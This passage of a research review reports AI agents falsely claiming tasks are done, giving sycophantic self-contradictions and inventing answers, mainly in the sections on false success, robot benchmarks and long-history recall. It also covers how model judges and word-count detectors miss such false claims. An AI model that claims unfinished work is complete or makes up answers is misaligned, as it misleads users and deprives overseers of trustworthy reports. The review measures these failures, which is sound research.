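In both middle rows, the last message contains every requirement, so the 14.3-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own wrong answers. The further 17.5 points disappear when the user restates the request, partly because this gives the model another chance to answer. For GPT-4o, at least, scattered requirements and a misleading history both seem to matter. This would help explain why deleting the model's replies achieves so little when the requirements remain scattered.

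### Asking a model to write down the rules

If scattered requirements are part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to have the model keep a list of them. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tried this with format rules, such as writing in capitals or staying under 80 words. A simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules over four to eight turns, and programs checked each reply against the rules in effect.

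Llama 3.1 8B followed 79% of the current rules and obeyed a withdrawn rule in 11% of the cases tested. It got every turn right in 27.5% of conversations. It did worse on all three measures when the researchers asked it to write down the current rules before each reply, following 59% of the current rules, obeying 16% of the withdrawn ones and getting every turn right in only 8.8% of conversations. Its written list matched the true one just 0.3% of the time.

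Like joint goal accuracy, an exact match is a strict standard, but the errors were substantive. The model left out rules, invented others based on the topic of the conversation, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Writing the state first had helped slightly in the hotel and train bookings studied by Dokme and Heck, but the slots there were fixed in advance, whereas here the model had to work out what belonged on the list.

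Training on conversations with known rules made the model's lists much more accurate but did not make the model follow them. After training, its list was exactly right on 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rules and 51% when the test included new kinds. On that second test, the model followed withdrawn rules 24.6% of the time, up from 13.0% before training. It could list a rule as withdrawn and then follow it in the same reply.

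Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to prefer replies that respected a withdrawal over replies that ignored it. This lowered the rate to 9.4%, and the share of completely correct conversations rose from 29.0% for the untrained model to 37.0%. However, the model's score on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.

When the researchers gave the untrained model a perfect list of current rules, it obeyed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time. When they also listed the withdrawn rules under a heading telling it not to follow them, the rate rose to 38.0%. Even a clear warning still shows the model the old rules, so it is safer to leave them out of its instructions.

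### Which remedies help?

Two of the studies tested remedies on GPT-4o-mini with the same four tasks, so we can roughly compare their results. Their starting scores differ slightly, partly because the second study revealed the shards in a more logical order.

| Remedy | Without it | With it | Single-turn control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the conversation | 53.6% | 54.7% | 86.9% |
| Retrieving facts with a memory system (Mem0) | 53.6% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
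| Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn | 50.4% | 61.8% | 86.8% |
| Repeating them once, at the end | 50.4% | 66.5% | 86.8% |
| Having a mediator rewrite the request | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% |

Storing and retrieving facts helped little by itself, as expected, since the facts were already in the conversation. The mediator did best, but it needs another model call. Its largest gain, 40 points, was on tool calls, where a single complete request also makes it natural to put all the calls in one reply. Repeating everything at the end would work less well in ordinary use than in the test, because nobody knows which message will be the last. In Handa and Azad's study, repeating earlier messages nearly closed the gap for some retrieval systems but not for others.

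Users can also do this themselves. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to collect everything said so far, then starting a new conversation with the result. This puts the requirements in one place and removes the earlier wrong answers. Users still have to check the summary, since a model that has lost track of the requirements may also summarise them wrongly.

Developers can instead train a model to handle the conversation as it stands. Chen and colleagues propose a method in which the teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the current request in one complete message. The student, which is the model being trained, receives the whole conversation, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Average accuracy across four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% after ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers.

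The gains were uneven. Tool calls improved by 21.5 points, though some of that may reflect a better reply format. After a rejected change, the new method did no better than ordinary training (38.6% and 39.1%), and Qwen3-8B got worse at arithmetic, falling from 37.9% to 23.3%. The gains still count against the intent-mismatch paper's claim that better training alone can't close the gap.

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to correct only the misunderstanding that caused a failure. In their example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records the opposite. It proposes an afternoon flight, which the user rejects. The rejection shows that something is wrong, but not which recorded requirement caused the problem.

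Their program, Loci, considers every flight the user might want. If $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants flight $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 when recorded requirement $i$ allows that flight and 0 when it doesn't, then the probability that the requirement is wrong is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)].$$

A requirement is more likely to be wrong if it excludes flights that otherwise fit well. Loci deletes a requirement if this probability is high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and keeps it if the probability is low. In free-form conversations on four subjects, assistants using Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than those using the best alternative. But the method needs an explicit record of the requirements and a list of possible answers. It also starts only after the user has rejected a proposal, so it can't help a customer who accepts a polite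 confirmation of the wrong flight.

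## Do models stay consistent across very long conversations?

Most of the conversations in those tests were only a few messages long, but people can use the same assistant for months, and an agent working on a large task can accumulate hundreds of thousands of words. Staying consistent over such a long history takes at least three abilities, and a single "memory" score can hide the differences between them.

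| Ability | Earlier in the history | Final message | A wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an old statement | While asking about car insurance, the user mentions buying a car last month | "When did I buy my car?" | An invented date |
| Knowing which statement is current | The user lives in Leeds, and later mentions moving to York | "Which city do I live in?" | "Leeds" |
| Not contradicting one's own replies | The assistant says that the step after connecting an e-reader to wifi is to register it | "It's on wifi, so I just choose a book now, right?" | "Exactly, enjoy your book!" |

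### Finding an old statement

One kind of test for this ability is called multi-round coreference, or MRCR. Chroma, a company that makes a search database, describes it as a test in which the model has to retrieve a particular one of several similar requests. For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain at eight different points in a conversation and then ask to see the third one again.

Scores on this test rose quickly in 2026. In March, the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on conversations of up to a million tokens with eight similar requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.3% for the new model on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reported 98.1%, up from 55.5% for the previous version. The best models have nearly solved this test,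 but it measures a narrow skill, since all eight poems remain valid and the user says exactly which one to find.

In ordinary use, people often mention the relevant fact only in passing. For *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about simulated users. For each question, they used a language model to simulate one or more conversations in which the user mentions the fact while asking for something else. People then edited these conversations, and the researchers placed them among unrelated ones. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 50 conversations and 115,000 tokens per question.

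In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the conversations that contained the evidence, but 60.6% when given the whole history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The questions and evidence were the same in both conditions, so the additional conversations caused the drop in accuracy.

By October 2026, ContextStream, which sells memory software, had reached 96.8% on LongMemEval-S. Its software searches the conversation history and passes selected parts to a language model. The company mentions a "tuning half" of the questions, so it seems to have adjusted its system on part of the test. Models that read the whole history unaided have done worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning switched off, scored 66.6% in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), and four open models scored between 19.2% and 38.0% in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*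 (2026). So LongMemEval-S is close to solved for a strong model with a good search system, but not for every model in use.

*ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that a model can pass this test without any memory system if its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) can hold the history. This objection matters more to someone choosing memory software than to a user, who only needs the reply to fit what they said.

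LoCoMo (2024), the other widely used test, consists of 50 long conversations between invented people, which language models wrote and human annotators edited. Its scores probably no longer separate good systems. ContextStream scored 95.7%, or 1,474 of 1,540 questions. But Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* found that 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong, and *DolphinBench* (2026) gives the count as 99 of 1,540. If the judge followed the answer key strictly, a system that answered every question truthfully would score only 93.6%, or 1,441 questions. ContextStream's higher score could come from a corrected key or a lenient judge. Penfield Labs found one judge setup that accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers that were on the right topic.

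LongMemEval contains some errors too, and they are hard to check by hand. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) at first listed a question about workshop costs as impossible to answer without inventing a $500 fee. A later automatic search found that the user had stated the fee.

### Which statement is current?

Wu and colleagues point out that LoCoMo doesn't test whether a system can handle updated facts about a user. LongMemEval includes 78 questions about such updates. CortexDB, another memory company, answered 76 of them (97.4%) correctly using Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 90.2% of the questions that combine several conversations.

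But these 78 questions may be easier than real life. Wu and colleagues chose the unrelated conversations so that they would rarely conflict with the user's details, which leaves few wrong values for a model to confuse with the right one. *MemTrace* (2026) instead asks about the current value, an earlier value and how a value changed, and repeats the test as the history grows. The table shows the scores of three models that received the whole history, first at two early checkpoints and then at two late ones.

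| Model | Current value | Earlier value | Course of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67.8 → 34.8 | 62.4 → 41.9 | 38.4 → 6.5 |

All three models did better on the current value than on earlier ones at first, but worse on it by the late checkpoints. It seems likely that old values pile up and compete with the new one, much as withdrawn values kept some of their influence in Dokme and Heck's experiments. If a longer history just made everything harder to find, scores on the current value would have no obvious reason to fall further than scores on an earlier one. The late questions may also have been harder in other ways, and these are small or fast models, not the strongest of 2026.

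A model can also give the right answer while mentioning a value it should have dropped. *MemOps* (2026) measures this leakage separately from accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than the open model Qwen3.6-27B, but Qwen had the lowest leakage of all the models tested. Leakage could increase when models had an incentive to reproduce the evidence in more detail. Similarly, *StateWise* found that listing withdrawn rules made a model follow them more often.

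Models still score very low when facts change over months. In *When Memory Spans Months*, the avatar company Genies describes its own test, in which even the strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 over a span of about three months. On questions that required several steps of reasoning over changing facts, every system scored zero except Claude Fable 5, which the company tried in a follow-up check.

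### Contradicting an earlier reply

Researchers studied self-contradiction before chatbots became widely popular. DECODE (2021) is a collection of conversations in which a speaker's last message contradicts one of their earlier ones, and researchers used it to train programs that detect contradictions. Related tests of persona consistency check whether a system's replies fit a short profile it was given, such as a job and a pet. In more recent tests, the user often prompts the contradiction by assuming something that conflicts with the model's own advice.

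The e-reader example comes from Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*. Their 273 conversations cover four tasks:

- following an instruction from the first message throughout (69 conversations)
- using a detail the user mentioned earlier, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy when the user asks for dessert recipes (113)
- returning to an earlier version of a document or plan (41)
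- staying coherent with the model's own replies (50)

For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a model judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the desserts it lists contain nuts. With these questions, the judge agreed with human raters 93% of the time.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 41.4%. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. On the late-2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the test, GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The increase is approximate because Scale Labs revised 54 items and changed the judge early in the year. A model's settings can also change its score considerably. In Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* table from the spring, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended reasoning and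 37.2% with the maximum amount, and Scale Labs doesn't explain the difference.

If every conversation counts equally, a model could fail all 50 self-coherence conversations, pass the rest, and score 81.7%, so a total of 82% doesn't show that models have stopped contradicting themselves. Scale Labs lists only totals for the newest models. The latest breakdown is in *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026), which reported in March that models had improved most at following early instructions and using earlier details. Self-coherence and returning to earlier versions remained difficult. The best score for using earlier details was 82.0%, compared with 57.5% for returning to earlier versions.

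Length can't explain these contradictions. The conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words, so the registration step is still recent when the model agrees to skip it. Models can also recall their own words when asked. CortexDB's system answered all 56 of the LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said in a single earlier conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues attribute the contradictions to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. A memory test wouldn't detect this fault, because its questions don't push the model towards a wrong answer.

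A model should contradict itself when its earlier instructions were wrong, and say so. The e-reader reply fails because the model drops a step for no reason and doesn't mention the change.

Spoken conversation is harder. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) uses 452 spoken conversations and adds cases in which users correct themselves mid-sentence. The best system on Scale Labs' late-2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 60.4%. Among systems that also reply in speech, the best score is 48.5%.

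### Are later questions simply harder?

A model's scores may fall during a conversation because the model loses track of it or because the later questions are harder. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, tried to separate these causes using real medical conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified professionals answer patients. They gave five models the patients' questions one at a time in 238 conversations. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

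GPT-5's score had fallen from 75.2 to 59.0 by the third question. The researchers then repeated the test with the physicians' answers in place of the model's earlier replies. If a model's own mistakes had caused the drop, this should have raised its score.

| Model | First question | Third question | Third question, after physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
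| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the physicians' answers, and no model came close to its first score. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores declined mainly because follow-up questions are inherently harder.

Their experiment is good evidence that the models' own errors were not the main cause of the drop. It doesn't establish that the questions were harder, because "difficulty" here means whatever drop remains after the replacement, including any trouble the models had connecting a follow-up with the patient's earlier messages. A better check would be to rewrite each follow-up as a standalone question, like the single-turn control for a sharded conversation. If scores stayed low, that would show the questions were harder.

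The scoring method could also have lowered the later scores. For full marks, a reply must include any safety advice the physician gave, even if the patient only wrote something like "That makes sense." A model could follow that conversation perfectly and still omit that advice. The replacement also changed the amount of text, since the physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386.

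The researchers also report that GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time just after a wrong reply and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. They describe this as errors compounding, but differences in the difficulty of patients' problems would produce the same pattern, and GPT-5 did no better when its wrong replies were removed. In any case, the original threads average only about 700 tokens, so the drop in GPT-5's score, though real, is not evidence about very long conversations.

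### Does the model admit that it doesn't know?

When a model can't find the answer in a long history, it can say so or make something up. LongMemEval has only 30 questions that call for "I don't know", and the audit's 1,540 LoCoMo questions don't include the adversarial ones, which are meant to catch systems that answer when they shouldn't. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) devotes half of its test to this problem.

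In one experiment, an agent saw six charts and app screens early in a conversation, which was then filled with unrelated programming and machine-learning tasks. At four points, the agent was asked the same 200 questions about the images, each time on a fresh copy of the conversation. Half of the questions had no answer but looked similar to those that did. The agent had to state whether it could answer, which item the information came from, and what the answer was.

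For $N$ answerable questions, let $z_i$ be 1 if the model says it can answer question $i$, $s_i$ be 1 if it names the right source, and $v_i$ be 1 if it gives the right answer. The Mirage Index is

$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,z_i = 1 \ \text{and}\ s_i v_i = 0\,],$$

which is the share of questions that the model says it can answer but for which it gets the answer, the source or both wrong. The table shows the opposite, the percentage of answerable questions for which both were right. At the last point, the agent's software had replaced part of the conversation with a summary.

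| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 | 80,000 | 100,000, with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 20.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

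GPT-5 barely changed, and its Mirage Index never exceeded 0.11, while the open models declined far more. The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because 80,000 tokens fill 20% of its context window and 63% of Gemma's. But the three Qwen models share a window size, and the larger ones declined less, so window size doesn't fully explain the difference. The Qwen models' ability to name the source declined similarly on a further 109 questions about other material, such as emails, invoices and code.

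The models also failed in different ways. At 80,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen said it could answer 96% of the answerable questions, and its Mirage Index was 0.78. The 30-billion-parameter version had an index of 0.09. It answered 41% of the questions correctly and wrongly said it couldn't answer about half. A user would find the larger model unhelpful but would seldom receive a false answer to an answerable question.

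The index of 0.78 combines wrong answers with a much less serious fault, right answers with a wrong or missing source. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen showed the second fault in 29% of cases, so at least 49 of the 78 percentage points were wrong answers. Liu and colleagues treat the right answers without a correct source as possible guesses. But in their example, the model correctly gives "leelin" as the username in a fitness profile and names no source. Nobody guesses a username like that, so the model must have got it from the conversation.

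The unanswerable questions are better evidence that models make up answers. GPT-5, the most stable model in the study, still answered 19% to 25% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 31% to 42% and Gemma 82% to 88%. The smallest Qwen answered 72% of them at 80,000 tokens, although, judging by its other scores, it had marked most of them as unanswerable. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

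### When a summary replaces the history

When a conversation is about to outgrow the context window, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. In MIRAGE, recall improved by 26 and 33 percentage points after compaction in the two smaller Qwen models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the summary made some of the evidence accessible again. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost another five points. These results cover only one compaction, and a long task may involve many.

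When GPT-5 wrote the summary with a source attached to every fact, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen named the right source for 95% of the answerable questions, up from 79%. But the share for which it got both the source and the answer right rose only from 44% to 47%, and that share fell for the other two Qwen models, so naming the right source doesn't prove that a model used it.

Compression can also discard facts before anyone knows they will matter. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024, it tended to overwrite crucial information as the conversation went on. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% of a sample of questions correctly, compared with 91.8% when the same model could read the full conversations.

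Another remedy is to make the agent look up the original material. At 80,000 tokens, requiring the Qwen models to use a retrieval tool before answering raised their scores by 14 to 21 points. After compaction, the same requirement lowered them by 8 to 26 points. In one case, the tool ran correctly but returned nothing. At 80,000 tokens, retrieval also raised the share of unanswerable questions that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen answered from 20% to 96%.

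OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier conversation for anything they omit. But a model also has to recognise when to search. In MIRAGE, the two smaller Qwen models had a retrieval tool throughout but never used it unless the researchers required them to.

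## How often do agents say a task is done when it is not?

When an agent stops working on a task, it usually tells the user how it went. A false success is a claim that the task is done when the system the agent acted on shows that it isn't. To count false successes, researchers need a record of the result that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

### Checking the result instead of the reply

Two benchmarks supply such a record. In tau2-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in 2025, a program plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company who wants something like a refund or help with a device. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to look up and change records. At the end, software compares the final state of the environment, $s_T$, with the state the task calls for, $s^*$, and computes the verifiable reward

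$$R = \mathbf{1}[s_T \text{ matches } s^*],$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Small test programs check whether the apps' data has changed as the task required. In the runs discussed below, an agent that finished could write "success" or "fail" in a status field. Because the claim and the result are both database entries, they can be compared without interpreting the agent's wording.

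A model that correctly describes an update may still fail to make it. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 40 tasks with real calendar, email and notes apps, and scored the final state of the apps. In a second version, the models only had to write the updates out as text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.8 with the real apps and 66.7 with text, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 59.7 and 64.6. These gaps don't measure how often the models falsely claimed to have finished, because writing out a calendar entry is easier than creating one. But they suggest that a score based on text alone would have been too high.

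### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second contained signs of admitted failure or an unfinished task, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "shall I proceed" and offers to transfer the customer to a person. A run counted as a false success if only the first list matched, as an honest failure if only the second did, and as ambiguous otherwise.

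The last column of the table is a calculation from Advani's figures. It assumes that every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (of failures) | Honest failure (of failures) | Ambiguous (of failures) | False share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
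| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% | 7% |

The 45% for the airline tells a developer what agents do when they fail. A customer who has just read a confirmation needs to know how often such confirmations are false. If $f$ is the share of runs that fail and $c$ is the share of failures in which the agent claims success, that figure is

$$\frac{fc}{fc + (1-f)}.$$

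For the airline, 393 of 1,797 runs failed, so $f$ is about 22%. About 177 of the failed runs ended with a false claim and 1,404 runs succeeded, so about 11% of the claims were false. Counting every ambiguous run as a false claim would raise this to about 15%. The share would also be higher if some successful agents never said they had finished.

The models differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of the database. These percentages are again shares of failures, so they don't show which model would mislead customers most often.

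The rate may be very low in telecom because the simulated customer can check the result independently. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, but a telecom customer who is told the phone is working can look and say that it isn't. Advani presents this as a hypothesis because only one domain worked this way, and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in subject and difficulty.

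### How sound are the labels?

The phrase lists are crude, but in a check of 200 runs, human labels matched the automatic ones for 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. The check left out the ambiguous runs.

A harder problem is that a failed run can end with a true statement. Suppose the airline's rules forbid a refund and the agent issues one anyway. The reward is 0 because the final state is wrong, and "Your refund has been processed" matches the first list, so the run counts as a false success even though the refund went through. Advani defines false success as claiming an action that did not occur, but matching phrases can't show whether the action occurred. A program could check this by comparing each claimed action with the log of database changes.

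Errors in the benchmark's answer key would also inflate the rates. As with the faulty labels in MultiWOZ, a wrong answer would cause a correct run to be marked as a failure, and the agent's truthful claim would be counted as a false success. Even a few errors would matter, because failures are a minority of runs. If 2% of all runs were wrongly marked as failures, those roughly 198 runs would make up about 11% of the 1,730 failures.

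### False success in personal apps

Advani also analysed published AppWorld runs by four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Developers had run each model with four agent designs. Two always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

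Changing the denominator hardly lowers the rate of false claims here. Agents with the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false, a much higher share than in customer service. By contrast, all 454 of their "fail" reports were correct.

Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures on easy tasks, compared with 70.1% on the hardest ones. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while agents that admitted failure made 37. Those that claimed success seem to have stopped early without checking the result. The strongest predictors of a false claim were long runs of calls that only read data, such as repeatedly fetching the same list of payments. The models tested are too old for the 71% to indicate how often agents falsely claim success in late 2026.

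### Can a judge or a word count find false claims?

A company can't compute a verifiable reward for conversations with real customers, because nobody has written down the correct final state in advance. It may use a model to judge each transcript. Advani tested five judges with five prompts on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The judges' AUROC for telling false successes from real ones ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple detector that counts words and pairs of words reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

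The judges gave lower failure scores to failed runs that ended with a claim of success than to those that ended with an admission of failure. Advani then had GPT-4o rewrite the endings of some of the honest failures to claim success, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, a message saying that a refund needed manual approval became one saying that the refund had gone through. This alone changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 cases each.

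The closing message explains only part of the problem. When Advani deleted it, four of the five judges improved, but the best score rose only from 0.576 to 0.640. The judges evidently also had trouble working out the result from the agent's actions. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification produced a score of 0.632. Advani compares this with 0.640 and concludes that the judges already had enough information but failed to use it. But the transcript in that test included the closing message, so the fairer comparison is with 0.576, and by that comparison the specification helped a little. Newer judges might also do better.

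The detector outperforms the best judge, but by less than some of the paper's figures suggest. Advani reports that if a company reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the detector would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the better comparison is 0.83 for the detector against 0.64 for the judge.

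The AppWorld results are even weaker evidence about judges. The detector scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but the test contained only failed runs, some with a false claim of success and some with an honest report of failure. A perfect judge would label all of them failures and score 0.5. The detector was predicting whether the agent had written "success" or "fail", which a monitor could read in the status field.

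A detector that counts words also works less well when the wording is unfamiliar. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.67–0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.79–0.83. In the rewriting experiment, the detector flagged only 10 of the 50 altered runs, although all 50 ended with a false claim. Advani therefore recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the database directly when more is at stake.

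### Robots that could have looked

A robot with a camera can often see that an action has failed, while an agent that books flights may not see that a change has failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two current agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or finding a fake coin with a balance. Software scored the results but never showed the agents the score, so they had to decide for themselves when they had finished.

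Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Of all completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false, so a person relying on either agent would have been misled by about one claim in every four or five.

The two ways of counting can lead to opposite conclusions. Bai and colleagues compared three ways for Claude Code to command the robot, with 90 episodes each. The numbers of failures and false claims below are calculated from their percentages.

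| How Claude Code gave commands | Failed episodes | False claims | Share of failures | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 38 | 27 | 71.1% | 30% |
| A fixed sequence of actions | 31 | 24 | 77.4% | 27% |
| A program that could look and adjust | 22 | 19 | 86.4% | 21% |

Programs produced the fewest false claims because the robot failed less often, although they had the highest share of failures that ended in a false claim. When Bai and colleagues added automatic retries after a failed grasp or placement, the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15. The share of failures that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the robot failed in 20 of 60 episodes instead of 16.

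Most of these failures were visible in images the agent already had. Bai and colleagues showed the last of those images to a fresh model, which recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In Codex's case, the fresh model was the same one that had made the claim. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate at which the fresh model calls a successful scene a failure, because a model that reports failure too readily would also catch most real failures. The agents also rarely checked their work before claiming success. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another look, and Codex 92.1%. On a physical robot, one Claude Code program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then reported that it had finished.

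*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, where it rarely made false claims. Each agent attempted 25 tasks three times and was supposed to end each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, but a limit on calls or time could stop it first.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
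|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Failed, admitted failure | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failed, made no claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| False share of success claims | 5% | 27% | 27% |

Many of Claude Opus 5's failures ended before it could make any claim. Among failures with an explicit claim, its claim was wrong about half the time in both versions, while GPT-6 Astra's was wrong in 3 of 17. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few cases.

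GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 71% of its failures in one robot benchmark but only 15% in the other. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the second benchmark had only 20 failures. The benchmarks used different tasks, cameras and robot controls. In CodeActionBench, the command that ends an attempt also has a field for the agent's yes-or-no verdict, and the instructions tell the agent to use that command when it can't proceed. In RUIBench, the agent could give up but did so in few of its failures. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so a false-success rate describes a model in a particular setup, and comparing models across benchmarks is risky.

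A low rate of false reports can also come from an agent that rarely reports anything. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses, where the agent saw only a first-person view and received no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report, such as "success" or "the lamp is on". Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. The open model InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it kept going until its steps ran out and never made a report.

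In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the object or changed anything that mattered. They note that the agent may have misjudged the scene or may have reported success just to end the episode, and that they can't tell which from their test. Telling the agents when they were too far from an object or when something blocked their path helped some models a great deal. With Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 percentage points but complete successes rose by only 0.9 points, partly because the model ran out of steps more often.

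### When the failure is in plain view

Researchers can put a failure directly into an agent's input to rule out that the agent missed it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed; for example, an attachment was missing or a program that tests code had crashed. Six models received the request and the error, and only had to write the reply. Human annotators labelled all 3,600 replies.

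Each model answered every task under three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | False success | Invented details | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose any limitation and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

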